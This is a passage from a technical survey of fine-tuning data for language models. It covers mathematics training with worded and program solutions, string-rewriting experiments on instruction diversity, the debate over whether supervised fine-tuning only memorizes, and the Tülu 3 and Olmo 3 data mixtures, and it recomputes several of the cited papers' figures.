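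| Training data | Form of the model's answers | All nine tests | Six open-answer tests | Three multiple-choice tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Words | 19.9 | 15.4 | 29.0 |
| WizardMath's data | Words | 27.0 | 26.7 | 27.6 |
| Words only | Words | 32.0 | 28.6 | 38.7 |
| Programs only | Programs | 41.0 | 47.7 | 27.6 |
| Both | Words | 33.0 | 30.1 | 38.8 |
| Both | Programs | 46.1 | 48.0 | 42.3 |
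| Both | Programs, then words | 47.9 | 50.3 | 43.3 |

A model trained on solutions written as programs scores nine points higher than one trained on solutions in words, with well under half as many examples, so the amount of data can't explain the lead. The two sets also contain different questions, and only the program set includes training data for NumGLUE, one of the nine tests. Without that test, the lead is still about eight points.

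The combined model leads the programs-only model by another 6.9 points, and 1.8 of these come from the fallback rule. With the rule, this model's score on SimulEq, a set of word problems that lead to simultaneous equations, falls from 48.2 to 41.2, although Yue and colleagues write that the rule improved every test. The rule only replaces programs that don't run, so it should never lower a score on open answers. The two rows of results must therefore differ in some other way, or one contains an error, so the figure of 1.8 is approximate. The rule added 2.3 points for the 13-billion-parameter model and 3.3 for the largest.

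The other five points come almost entirely from the multiple-choice tests. When both models answer with programs, the one that also trained on solutions in words is 0.3 points ahead on open-answer questions and almost 15 points ahead on multiple choice. The programs-only model scored 25.9 on questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, and 28.3 on the mathematics questions in MMLU, compared with the 25 expected from guessing among four options.

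That could mean that the worded solutions taught abstract reasoning, which these tests partly require, or that they taught the model to match a result to a lettered option. The worded half of MathInstruct contains 90,000 solutions to multiple-choice questions, and a model that has seen few of these may do badly when asked which option is closest to its number. The second explanation seems more likely to me because the gain did not also appear on open answers, but the experiment can't rule out either.

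Training on solutions in one format did little to improve the model's solutions in the other. Adding 69,000 programs to the training data raised the average score for solutions written in words by only one point, from 32.0 to 33.0. The combined model works much like two separate models with shared parameters.

MAmmoTH performed better when built on Code Llama, a version of Llama-2 with extra training on code, averaging 52.0 at the same size. Yue and colleagues believe that the extra code also improved general reasoning. Their own scores are evidence against this, because the Code Llama version averages 24.7 when it answers in words, compared with 33.0 for the Llama-2 version. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from controlled pretraining experiments. Standalone programs improved programming but competed with difficult mathematics.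 Text that mixes code or mathematics with explanation better accounted for the reasoning gains that people often credit to code.

### What WizardMath's narrow data cost

WizardMath scored 54.9 on GSM8K, slightly above the combined MAmmoTH model's 53.6, but it did worse than the untuned Llama-2 on the multiple-choice tests. The gap was widest at 70 billion parameters, where WizardMath scored 13.2 on the SAT questions and the untuned model scored 51.3. A score so far below chance suggests that WizardMath often named no valid option. It may have lost the ability to answer in the required form more than its mathematical ability.

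One of WizardMath's scores is also doubtful. Yue and colleagues give the 7-billion-parameter version the same score, 36.1, on NumGLUE and on SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems. *ToRA* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) reports 57.3 for SVAMP. Using that figure raises WizardMath's average from 27.0 to 29.3 and reduces the advantage of MathInstruct's worded solutions from five points to less than three.

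### Adding sources one at a time

Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on a growing list of sources. The "AVG" column in their results should show how far each mixture's average is from the full dataset's average. In five of the seven rows, it instead gives the full dataset's average minus the row's MMLU score. The gap for the untuned model is also wrong, so the averages in this table are calculated from the individual test scores.

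| Training data | Printed gap | Recomputed average | Six open-answer tests | Three multiple-choice tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 19.9 | 15.4 | 29.0 |
| GSM8K | 22.7 | 30.3 | 32.7 | 25.6 |
| + MATH | 19.5 | 37.3 | 42.2 | 27.7 |
| + Camel-Math | 19.2 | 37.9 | 42.8 | 28.1 |
| + AQuA-RAT | 4.8 | 45.5 | 46.2 | 44.1 |
| + NumGLUE | 3.4 | 47.0 | 50.3 | 40.4 |
| Older solutions only | 9.0 | 38.9 | 39.7 | 37.1 |
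| Full MathInstruct | none | 47.9 | 50.3 | 43.3 |

Including AQuA-RAT raised the average score by 7.6 points, although the gain looks like 14.4 in the printed column. About 70% of the increase comes from the multiple-choice tests, where scores rose by 20.7 points on AQuA-RAT's own test, 14.4 on MMLU and 13.0 on the SAT questions. Four of the six open-answer scores changed by less than a point.

Before this step, the model solved 57% of GSM8K but did little better than guessing on the SAT questions. It likely struggled with the multiple-choice format, which AQuA-RAT gives it a lot of practice with. But its score on SimulEq, which has no answer options, also rose by 15 points. AQuA-RAT contains many algebra word problems, so that gain probably came from learning mathematics. Training on the same questions with the options removed would separate the two effects.

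Size is a weak explanation for the gains, even though the training set grows at every step. Camel-Math's 50,000 examples added only 0.6 points, while MATH's 14,000 added 7.0. The order of the sources may matter, though, since a later source can add only what the earlier ones left out.

Scores on unseen tests rose mainly when a related source was added to the training mixture. The score on the Mathematics test rose from 20.5 to 50.1 when MATH was added, and SimulEq scores improved with AQuA-RAT and NumGLUE. The score on SVAMP, which resembles GSM8K, was 65.4 with GSM8K alone and 64.1 after four more sources were added.

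A model trained on only the five main sources also scores within a point of one trained on the full dataset, and matches it on questions with open answers. MathQA, TheoremQA and College-Math therefore add very little, if anything. Guha and colleagues later found that fewer sources can even be better when training on long reasoning traces.

Removing the six subsets with GPT-4's solutions lowers the score by nine points, although they supply only 13% of the examples. Most of their questions stay in the dataset with solutions in words, so the experiment mainly tests the value of the programs. The decoding rule probably exaggerates the loss. It made the model try a program first, a format in which it had little relevant practice, and a program that ran but gave a wrong answer prevented it from trying words. On GSM8K, the model trained without GPT-4's solutions scored 31.4, while the words-only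 model scored 49.2.

### Words and programs in the same solution

Each MathInstruct solution is written either in words or as a program. Gou and colleagues trained models to switch between the two within a solution. The model writes a plan in words, writes a program, receives the interpreter's output and continues in words, with up to three programs per problem. Researchers now call this tool-integrated reasoning. GPT-4 wrote 16,000 such solutions to GSM8K and MATH questions. The training loss covers the words and programs but not the interpreter's output.

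To compare formats directly, the researchers trained Llama-2 on equal amounts of data from MATH. Solutions that mixed words and programs beat words alone by 29.0 points and programs alone by 6.7. This comparison avoids the differences in dataset size and questions that complicate the MathInstruct results. MATH questions also aren't multiple-choice, so the gain can't come from choosing answer letters. Training on separate worded solutions barely improved MAmmoTH's programs on open-answer questions, but putting words in the same solution as the program helped here.

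The benefit of including words depended on the topic. In a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model, leaving them out lowered the score by 16.3 points in precalculus but only 0.9 in counting and probability. The trained models averaged 1.02 rounds of tool use per problem, so they rarely went back to correct a program. The words must therefore have helped mostly with planning before the program and stating the answer after it.

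### Python for models with long reasoning traces

By 2025, developers were training models on long reasoning traces. Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, wanted training solutions that ran code partway through, but could not get DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B, the strongest open reasoning models, to write them, even with examples in the prompt. They had more success with an ordinary instruction-following model lightly trained on long traces. It wrote 1.2 million solutions, but much of the code was irrelevant or only repeated a calculation from the text.

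The researchers then had another model label every piece of code by whether it produced a new result and how much work it saved. They kept solutions in which code did something substantial, such as searching through all possible cases. This and other filters left 15,000 solutions, about one in 80. Fine-tuning QwQ-32B on them taught it to use Python, and two further rounds of generation produced 1.7 million solutions. Together with 3.2 million solutions in words, these make up OpenMathReasoning. An early model from the project won a competition by correctly answering 34 of 50 olympiad-style problems.

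Code helped some models more than others. On AIME 2025, the final 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 49.5% in words and 39.7% with Python. It failed to finish 40% of its Python solutions within the token limit, compared with 2% of those in words. When Moshkov and colleagues took the most common answer from 64 attempts, Python scored higher, 70.0% to 66.7%. Unfinished attempts give no answer and are therefore not counted, which may explain the reversal. The 14-billion-parameter model finished 96% of its Python solutions and scored higher with code than in words on the harder HMMT competition problems, 58.6% to 52.1%.

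These scores compare two ways of prompting one trained model, so they don't isolate the effect of mixing formats in training. Another result from the project comes closer. The researchers averaged the parameters of a model trained on words (weighted 30%) and a version of it trained further on 15,000 Python solutions (weighted 70%). The merged model scored 69.1%, compared with 62.9% for the word model and 66.8% for the Python model, and ran code less than a third as often as the Python model. But merging two finished models may not have the same effect as training one model on mixed data.

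Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025) went further in *Nemotron-Math*, with 7.5 million solutions that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b generated at three levels of reasoning effort, each with and without Python. A 30-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on this data solved 96.0% of AIME 2025 with Python and 84.8% without it. The 7-billion-parameter MAmmoTH solved 31.5% of MATH, an easier benchmark.

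Du and colleagues also ran the coverage test that MathInstruct lacks, at a fixed budget. They replaced half of a set of competition-forum problems with examples from two question-and-answer sites, which have more university-level mathematics. Scores on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, rose by between 0.1 and 2.1 points in all six settings, and competition scores mostly held steady or improved. The researchers note that the new examples resemble the exam questions more closely, so this small gain, too, may come from using a related source.

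### Losing the ability to reason without tools

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of including solutions in words alongside Python solutions in the training data. The study started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, and kept the difficulty of the training problems similar across mixtures. The table gives the model's scores on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems.

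| Fine-tuning data | Score without Python | Answers cut off without Python | Score with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | 0% | 50.3 |
| Python solutions only | 34.1 | 44% | 53.5 |
| Python and text-only solutions | 49.0 | 19% | 53.0 |

Training on Python solutions alone lowered the model's score by 20 points when it had no interpreter. Adding text-only solutions recovered about three quarters of the loss and barely changed the score with Python. On a second competition, the score with Python rose from 75.0 to 78.3.

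In one transcript, the model had no interpreter but wrote a Python program anyway, made up its output and reasoned from the invented result. It did this for several cases in a row, then rewrote the same line of code more than 1,500 times until it reached the 81,920-token limit.

Before fine-tuning, by contrast, the model made only 0.07 calls per problem when given access to Python, and its score still fell by four points. Ordinary instruction-following models seem more flexible. In *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) got such models to alternate between words and code without fine-tuning, using as few as five training problems. Some matched or beat the reasoning models built on the same base.

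The choice of problems also affected how much the student gained from Python solutions. Cheng and colleagues had the teacher attempt each problem several times with and without Python, then kept the problems where Python helped substantially. A student trained on these problems scored 75.0 with Python on the second competition, compared with 69.6 for one trained on randomly chosen problems. On BeyondAIME, the difference was only 1.2 points.

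After fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning, presenting every problem both with and without Python. The final 4-billion-parameter model scored 71.3 on BeyondAIME with Python and 58.5 without it, four points above where it started.

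## String rewriting and puzzles: how many instructions a model needs

Adding a source to Flan 2022 or MathInstruct changes the subjects, the answer format and the quality of the data at once. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, avoided this problem by using an artificial task in which every instruction has the same form and every training answer is correct. With one million training examples, models that saw fewer than about 300 different instructions could not follow new ones, while models that saw 1,000 or more could. The number of different instructions also matters in a later dispute over whether supervised fine-tuning merely memorises, because the best-known evidence came from models trained on a single version of the instructions.

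### Replacing one string with another

An instruction in this task is a replacement rule, written x → y, and an input is a string of letters. The model must replace the leftmost x in the string with y.

One example applies the rule iss → art to the input "mississippi". The letters "iss" occur at positions two to four and five to seven. The rule replaces only the first occurrence, so the output is m + art + issippi, or "martissippi". The input "canada" contains no "iss", so the correct output is "canada", unchanged.

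Markov algorithms, which are ordered lists of such rules, can express any computation. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to study the task, though their models apply only one rule once.

In *ONLY-IF* (2024), Zhang, Wang and Charton trained small six-layer transformers from scratch with a vocabulary of 29 tokens. Most inputs were 50 letters long, and the patterns were 20 letters long. They tested the models on 100,000 examples with rules that were absent from training.

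### One million examples, divided differently

The number of rules $I$ and the number of inputs per rule $S$ always satisfied

$$I\times S=1{,}000{,}000$$

A model trained on 100 rules had 10,000 example strings for each, while one trained on 100,000 rules had only ten for each. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised to new ones. Accuracy rose sharply at around 400 rules, and models trained on 1,000 or more always generalised. Elsewhere, the same papers give the limit as 500, so the exact figure is approximate.

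A likely explanation is that a model trained on few rules can store each replacement in its parameters and recall it when the pattern appears. That works for every training example but fails on any new rule. With thousands of rules, copying the replacement from the prompt becomes the easier way to reduce the loss. Zhang and colleagues didn't examine this, but *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes the same shift from memorising to generalising in other toy tasks, including linear regression. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) found that small models represent unfamiliar tasks in directions nearly at right angles to those for memorised tasks. These directions emerged only when the training tasks were varied enough.

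Under the fixed budget, the models with 100 rules also saw each rule far more often, and that repetition might encourage memorising by itself.

### Rules that don't apply and rules that rarely appear

In a second version, between 10% and 50% of the inputs did not contain the pattern, and the model had to return them unchanged. Models trained on few rules copied every input, even when the rule applied. This shortcut is easy to learn. If 10% of 100,000 examples need no change and the rest are split evenly among 100 rules, copying is correct for 10,000 examples, while each rule accounts for only 900. Models again needed about 400 rules to generalise, and the proportion of unchanged inputs made little difference.

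Real collections are also lopsided, with some tasks far more common than others. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues distributed the million examples by a power law:

$$f(x)=\alpha x^{\alpha-1},\qquad 0<x\le 1$$

For $\alpha$ below 1, the most common fraction $q$ of the rules receives a share $q^{\alpha}$ of the examples, so a smaller $\alpha$ means a more uneven mixture. With 1,000 rules, accuracy dropped steeply once $\alpha$ fell below 0.2, but it barely dropped with 10,000 or more.

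Rarity can't fully explain why a model needs more rules when a few of them dominate the training data. Zhang and colleagues reason that rules with less than 0.1% of the examples are barely visible to the model, which leaves it with too few effective rules. But 0.1% of a million examples is 1,000, and their main experiment worked with ten per rule. By the formula, at $\alpha=0.1$ the most common of 1,000 rules gets half the examples, and the rarer 500 still get about 130 each. With 10,000 rules, the most common gets 40% and the rarer half get about 13 each, yet the model still generalises. A few dominant rules may instead make memorising more rewarding, so that the model needs more of the other rules to counteract them.

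### Many rules of the same kind

Training on many rules is not enough if the rules all look alike. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues restricted the patterns to one of three shapes: repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated blocks (abcabc) or mirrored blocks (abccbaabc). They trained models on patterns with many repetitions and tested them on patterns with few. A model trained on one shape could apply new rules with the same number of repetitions, but its accuracy on less repetitive ones was zero. Mixing repeated letters with repeated blocks didn't help. Models trained on all three shapes did generalise, even to unrestricted patterns, but they needed more than 500 rules. With 5,000, they reached high accuracy.

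Varied inputs helped too. In another test, the pattern occurred between 1 and 20 times in each string. A model trained on 1,000 rules scored 41% when every training string contained the pattern once, and 94% when the training strings contained it 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 times. With 500 rules, the varied inputs raised accuracy from 0% to 62%. With 200 rules, both models scored zero. The number of rules a model needs thus depends partly on how varied its training inputs are.

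### Does the pattern hold for pretrained models?

A pretrained model can already replace strings, so Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-2 a harder task in which it also had to encrypt the replacement by shifting each letter along the alphabet. For example, replacing "cat" with "dog" at a shift of one gives "eph". When trained on few rules, the model handled only sentences that needed no change, but training on more rules helped, as before.

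In the next test, the model had to match an algebraic rule such as $a^2-b^2=(a+b)(a-b)$ to a longer expression in which $a$ might be $2x+5$. In *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models’ Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2025), Mistral-7B trained on 50,000 examples solved 44% of problems with unseen rules after learning 10 rules, and 80% after learning 40. On more deeply nested expressions, accuracy rose from 33% to 58%. Variety helped, but the results show no sign of a threshold in the hundreds. A pretrained model that knows some algebra can apply new rules after training on only a few.

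The researchers then fine-tuned two code models on 20,000 examples, replacing some of the programming exercises with general requests from the Alpaca dataset. Each score is an average across two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and a stricter version of each.

| General requests among 20,000 examples | DeepSeek-Coder | CodeQwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 2,000 | 67.1 | 68.1 |
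| 3,000 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| 4,000 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 5,000 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

Both models did best with 10% general requests. The gains are modest, and the 4,000 row probably contains a copying error, since both models have identical scores on all four tests. DeepSeek-Coder's improvement came mostly from HumanEval, where its score rose from 62.2 to 68.3, a gain of ten problems out of 164. Its MBPP score fell from 75.7 to 75.4. Replacing some of the Alpaca data with rationales from Kim and colleagues' CoT Collection raised CodeQwen's best average by only 0.4 points, and lowered the average for the mixture with 3,000 general examples.

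*ONLY-IF* emphasizes that 20,000 mixed examples beat 75,000 programming examples, 67.1 to 66.4. That margin is small, and the training methods also differed, since Zhang and colleagues updated all the parameters in the 75,000-example runs and used a lighter method for the smaller ones.

For general-purpose training, they started with UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, programming and logic problems, and added OpenOrca, which contains Flan tasks with GPT-written explanations.

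| Training data for Mistral-7B | Overall average | Instruction following (IFEval) | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 UltraInteract | 41.0 | 24.0 | 50.3 |
| 30,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 47.6 | 46.6 | 51.6 |
| 80,000 UltraInteract | 41.7 | 24.7 | 51.6 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 44.9 | 43.9 | 49.0 |

The model trained on 20,000 mixed examples has a higher overall average than the one trained on 80,000 from UltraInteract alone, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than volume. But without IFEval, the UltraInteract model scores higher. OpenOrca taught the mixed-data model to obey precise instructions, which UltraInteract hardly covers, and helped far less with everything else. The averages call for some caution, because IFEval would have to make up about 35% of the overall score in the first row and 80% in the second for the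 columns to agree.

So a little variety also helps with real data, but the sharp threshold disappears, and the best amount depends on what the tests measure.

### Training on a single rule

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) made the strongest claim against fine-tuning. It compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces its own attempts and training favours those that earn a reward. One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards into a formula equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was street navigation, where the model learned to answer with compass directions and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated which rule applied.

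The researchers briefly fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, then continued training it with one method or the other, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives success rates under the changed rule. For navigation, the rate is the percentage of individual steps the model got right.

| Task | Starting point | After RL | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
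| Cards as an image | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation as text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

Fine-tuning did serious damage, while RL improved results on the card game by only three or four points. Those gains depended on letting the model revise its answer after a program had checked it, and with just one check they shrank to about half a point. Every RL run that skipped fine-tuning failed, because the model's answers rambled and gave RL nothing to reward. RL also couldn't fix a model that had already been fine-tuned too long on one rule.

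Chu and colleagues trained on the equivalent of one instruction in the string experiments. If every training prompt says "jacks, queens and kings count as 10", a model can learn to give the right answers without using that sentence. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning itself prevents generalisation or whether the training data never required it.

### Changing the wording

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this with the same card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on Sokoban with the moves called up, down, left and right. At test time, the prompt gave the moves other names, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

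Both models scored zero. When Lin and colleagues kept the new names in the prompt but graded the answers by the old ones, Qwen scored 93% and Llama 90%. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed before.

To fix this, Lin and colleagues varied that part in new training data. Each Sokoban example used four random words as names for the moves, and the card examples used many different values for the face cards. They also tried training on responses that included a chain of thought. The percentages below give Qwen first and then Llama, and the Sokoban column is averaged over three sets of names.

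| Training | Sokoban, new move names | Face cards worth 5 or 7 | Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0 / 0 | 24 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| Answers only, varied wording | 88 / 88 | 71 / 68 | 7 / 6 |
| Chain of thought | 58 / 32 | 90 / 92 | 86 / 86 |
| Chain of thought, varied wording | 98 / 96 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 |
| RL after brief fine-tuning | 67 / 19 | 84 / 85 | 80 / 76 |

Varied wording fixed almost all the failures on Sokoban. Lin and colleagues say that it also resolves the failures Chu and colleagues reported, but their own results for the card game contradict this. In the last column, which shows the rule change from the original study, varied wording without a rationale left accuracy at 6% or 7%. All the training values were 10 or lower, so the models had to calculate with numbers they hadn't been trained on as well as read a new rule. Adding chains of thought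 raised accuracy substantially on this test.

Wording can't explain every result from Chu and colleagues either. Lin and colleagues used only text, but Chu and colleagues also trained a model on images of black cards and tested it on red ones, with the rules unchanged. Fine-tuning lowered the model's success rate from 23.6% to 13.7%, while RL raised it to 41.2%.

### Harder puzzles

To test difficulty separately, Lin and colleagues kept the Sokoban training puzzles small, with one box on a six-by-six grid. The harder tests had a ten-by-ten grid, two boxes, or both. The harder card games included numbers from 14 to 19 or a fifth card. Scores are again percentages for Qwen and Llama, averaged over the three Sokoban tests.

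| Training | Harder Sokoban | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 39 / 30 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| Answers only, varied wording | 32 / 26 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| Chain of thought | 46 / 47 | 80 / 80 | 26 / 18 |
| Chain of thought, varied wording | 57 / 52 | 84 / 82 | 29 / 23 |
| RL after brief fine-tuning | 27 / 8 | 69 / 65 | 22 / 37 |

Varied wording on its own did not help with harder card games and slightly lowered the Sokoban scores. Chains of thought helped in every case, most with larger numbers, where a model can apply familiar steps to unfamiliar values. With a fifth card, the search is longer, and no method reached 40%.

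These results support fine-tuning less strongly than the title suggests. The chains of thought came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with RL, so the fine-tuned models were imitating the output of the method they were being compared with. The RL comparison in Sokoban was also weak. The RL-trained Llama solved only 43% of puzzles of the kind it had trained on, and the reward required it to match one expert move, even where another might have worked. The researchers also chose the best checkpoint by its average over the reported tests, which inflates the scores in every row.

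The comparison between kinds of training data is more reliable because the fine-tuned models differ mainly in the examples they imitated. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trace much of the gap to data, using real mathematics problems.

### Each task has its own threshold

Nothing suggests that 300 or 400 is a general requirement. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) studies parity tasks, in which the answer depends on whether a hidden selection of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. When the selection had three bits, the number of training tasks needed grew with the number of input bits, $D$, roughly as $D\log D$.

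The tasks also have to be spread out. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) represents linear tasks as points on a sphere and trains models on one region of it. The models generalised to the opposite side only once the region's angle passed about 120 degrees, whatever the dimension of the task. This matches the string experiments with restricted patterns, where thousands of similar rules weren't enough.

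Real sources have no such clean measure of distance, and they differ in quality. The string rules are all equally good, with no wrong answers or confusing explanations, so the experiments can show that variety helps when quality is constant. They don't show whether a curator should accept a new subject if a tenth of its answers are wrong. A string experiment could test this by giving some rules faulty training answers and measuring how many extra rules make up for them, but Zhang and colleagues kept every answer correct.

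## Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: a general-purpose mixture built skill by skill

A general assistant has to solve problems, write code, hold a conversation and refuse dangerous requests. The data available for these skills are much messier than Zhang and colleagues' string rules. The Allen Institute published two mixtures for such an assistant, Tülu 3 in 2024 and Olmo 3 in 2025, along with many of the experiments behind them. Its researchers chose the data mostly by measuring one skill at a time. Most parts of the Tülu 3 mixture improved the skill they targeted and changed little else. One large gain, in following precise instructions, disappeared on tests with other types of instructions.

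### Building the Tülu 3 mixture

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, first trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on the mixture from their previous project, Tülu 2, to find the skills where it lagged behind the best models. For each of these skills, they collected public datasets or had other models write new examples. They then trained separate models, each meant to do well at only one skill. Training a mathematics model, for instance, showed roughly how high the mathematics scores could go with the data at hand.

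The researchers merged the best mixture for each skill into a first general version. They then added and removed datasets to bring weak skills closer to the scores those single-skill mixtures had reached, and reduced oversized sources. They also removed training data that overlapped with the tests, which lowered scores slightly. A dataset counted as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any test. When a contaminated dataset overlapped with a test used during development, they dropped all of it if the model did about as well without it. If the model did worse, they removed only the matching examples.

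Mathematics makes up 36% of the examples in the final mixture, and code makes up 15%. Conversation, safety, multilingual requests, and older language tasks (grouped with a little table data) make up 10% to 12% each. Only 3% of examples train the model to follow precise instructions that a program can check.

The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 60.1 over twelve tests after fine-tuning on this mixture, compared with 48.3 with the Tülu 2 mixture. Its IFEval score rose most, from 42.3 to 72.8. The pretrained model also mattered a lot. After training on the same mixture, Llama 3.1 scored 31.5 on MATH, while the slightly smaller Qwen 2.5 scored 49.4.

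### What each part contributed

Lambert and colleagues removed four parts of the final mixture, one at a time, and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model each time. The shares and the last column of this table are calculated from their published figures.

| Part removed | Share of examples | Average of 12 tests | Tests that fell most | Average of the other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60.1 | | |
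| Safety data | 12% | 58.0 | Safety, 93.1 to 74.7 | 57.1 to 56.5 |
| WildChat | 11% | 58.9 | AlpacaEval, 12.4 to 7.5 | 64.4 to 63.5 |
| Persona prompts | 30% | 58.6 | IFEval, 72.8 to 53.6 | 58.9 to 59.0 |
| Mathematics | 36% | 58.2 | GSM8K, 76.2 to 64.1; MATH, 31.5 to 23.5 | 61.3 to 61.1 |

Mathematics data make up more than a third of the mixture, yet removing them barely changed the average score on the ten other tests. Safety data also had little effect outside the safety test, so a curator can include them with almost no loss in other skills.

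WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, was more broadly useful. Removing it lowered ten of the twelve scores, most of them slightly. The largest relative drop was on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares a model's responses to everyday requests with GPT-4 Turbo's.

The persona prompts are synthetic requests that GPT-4o wrote from short descriptions of imaginary people. Lambert and colleagues conclude that these data improved every skill they targeted, but GSM8K rose from 76.2 to 76.8 without them. Persona prompts make up about 220,000 of the 334,000 mathematics examples, yet removing them lowered MATH by only 1.4 points, so the other 114,000 must account for most of what the model learned about mathematics. The model's average score excluding IFEval was just as high with 285,000 fewer examples.

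The drops in the overall average are too large to be due to chance, since five training runs on the full mixture with different random seeds had averages between 59.8 and 60.1. But the comparison slightly favours the full mixture, because the researchers used the best of those runs. Part of the drops may also come from having less data, because each removal made the dataset smaller. In a separate test, the average kept rising with larger samples of the mixture, although the score fell on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

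### Olmo 3: one dataset for thinking, one for answering

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built two fine-tuning datasets. Dolci Think SFT trains a model to write a long reasoning trace before it answers. Dolci Instruct SFT trains a model to answer directly, since people mostly ask chatbots for advice and information and don't want to wait for a trace. The table compares their contents with Tülu 3's by share of examples.

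| Type of data | Tülu 3 | Dolci Think (7B model) | Dolci Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36% | 38% | 13% |
| Code | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| Logic puzzles and other checkable reasoning | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Conversation | 12% | 4% | 14% |
| Precise instructions | 3% | 16% | 6% |
| Science | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Safety | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Multilingual | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Tool use | 0% | 0% | 11% |
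| Older language tasks, tables and other | 10% | under 1% | 4% |
| Number of examples | 939,344 | 2,268,468 | 2,152,112 |

The Think dataset contains fewer distinct problems than examples. Its largest source has 753,000 mathematics examples but only about 47,000 problems, because it includes 16 solutions to each problem.

Many of the requests were reused. Ettinger and colleagues took the safety requests and some of the chat requests from Tülu 3 and had DeepSeek R1 write new responses with reasoning traces. For the Instruct dataset, they removed the traces from some 99,000 science examples and kept the answers. The two datasets therefore share nearly all of these science questions but differ in whether the responses show their reasoning.

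The researchers also sorted the requests by topic. They removed or reduced those that were no use to a text model, such as requests for images, and cut back on simple greetings. Other filters removed traces that were unfinished, very repetitive or mentioned another company's model. The benchmarks don't measure most of these flaws, so the researchers also judged candidate models by their answers to handwritten questions.

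The tool-use data combine two sources because neither had enough variety alone. About 29,000 examples record a model working with real search and literature tools, but they cover only 11 functions. Another 200,000 are simulations in which language models generated the user's and assistant's messages and the tool's replies. These cover 42,600 functions, but only 24% of the simulations involve several steps for one request, compared with about half of the real examples.

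### Adding one category at a time

The experiments behind the Think mixture added up to 100,000 examples from one category to a base of 100,000, without a control of equal size. Ettinger and colleagues found that each dataset helped on at least one test, so they kept at least part of every one. That is a very low bar. If a useless dataset raised or lowered each of nine scores at random, the chance of at least one increase would be

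$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^9=\tfrac{511}{512}$$

Real scores don't vary independently, so the exact figure would differ, but almost any dataset would still pass. The final mixture's largest code source, a set of 467,000 Python examples, had lowered the average from 39.2 to 36.9 when it replaced the code in the base mixture.

Similar experiments for the Instruct dataset show each category's effect more clearly. The researchers again started with 100,000 examples, and this table shows four of the eight additions.

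| Training data | Average of 8 tests | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mixture | 29.0 | 61.7 | 30.1 | 6.6 | 23.2 | 5.8 |
| + WildChat | 30.9 | 59.7 | 32.2 | 6.9 | 23.2 | 19.2 |
| + precise instructions | 30.7 | 74.1 | 42.2 | 7.9 | 14.6 | 5.5 |
| + mathematics | 29.3 | 54.0 | 39.7 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 5.4 |
| + safety | 27.0 | 56.0 | 28.2 | 6.5 | 14.0 | 6.8 |

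WildChat more than tripled the AlpacaEval score in one experiment. In another, adding it to the Think base together with a smaller chat dataset doubled the score from 19.0 to 38.5. Real conversations also improved the model's answers to everyday requests in the Tülu 3 ablation.

Precise-instruction data raised IFEval by 12 points but lowered HumanEval, a programming test, by almost nine. HumanEval also fell in the Think experiment, from 35.4 to 25.0. More surprisingly, the precise-instruction data raised GSM8K scores more than the mathematics data did. They may have taught the model to give its final answer in the form the grader expected, since MATH scores hardly changed.

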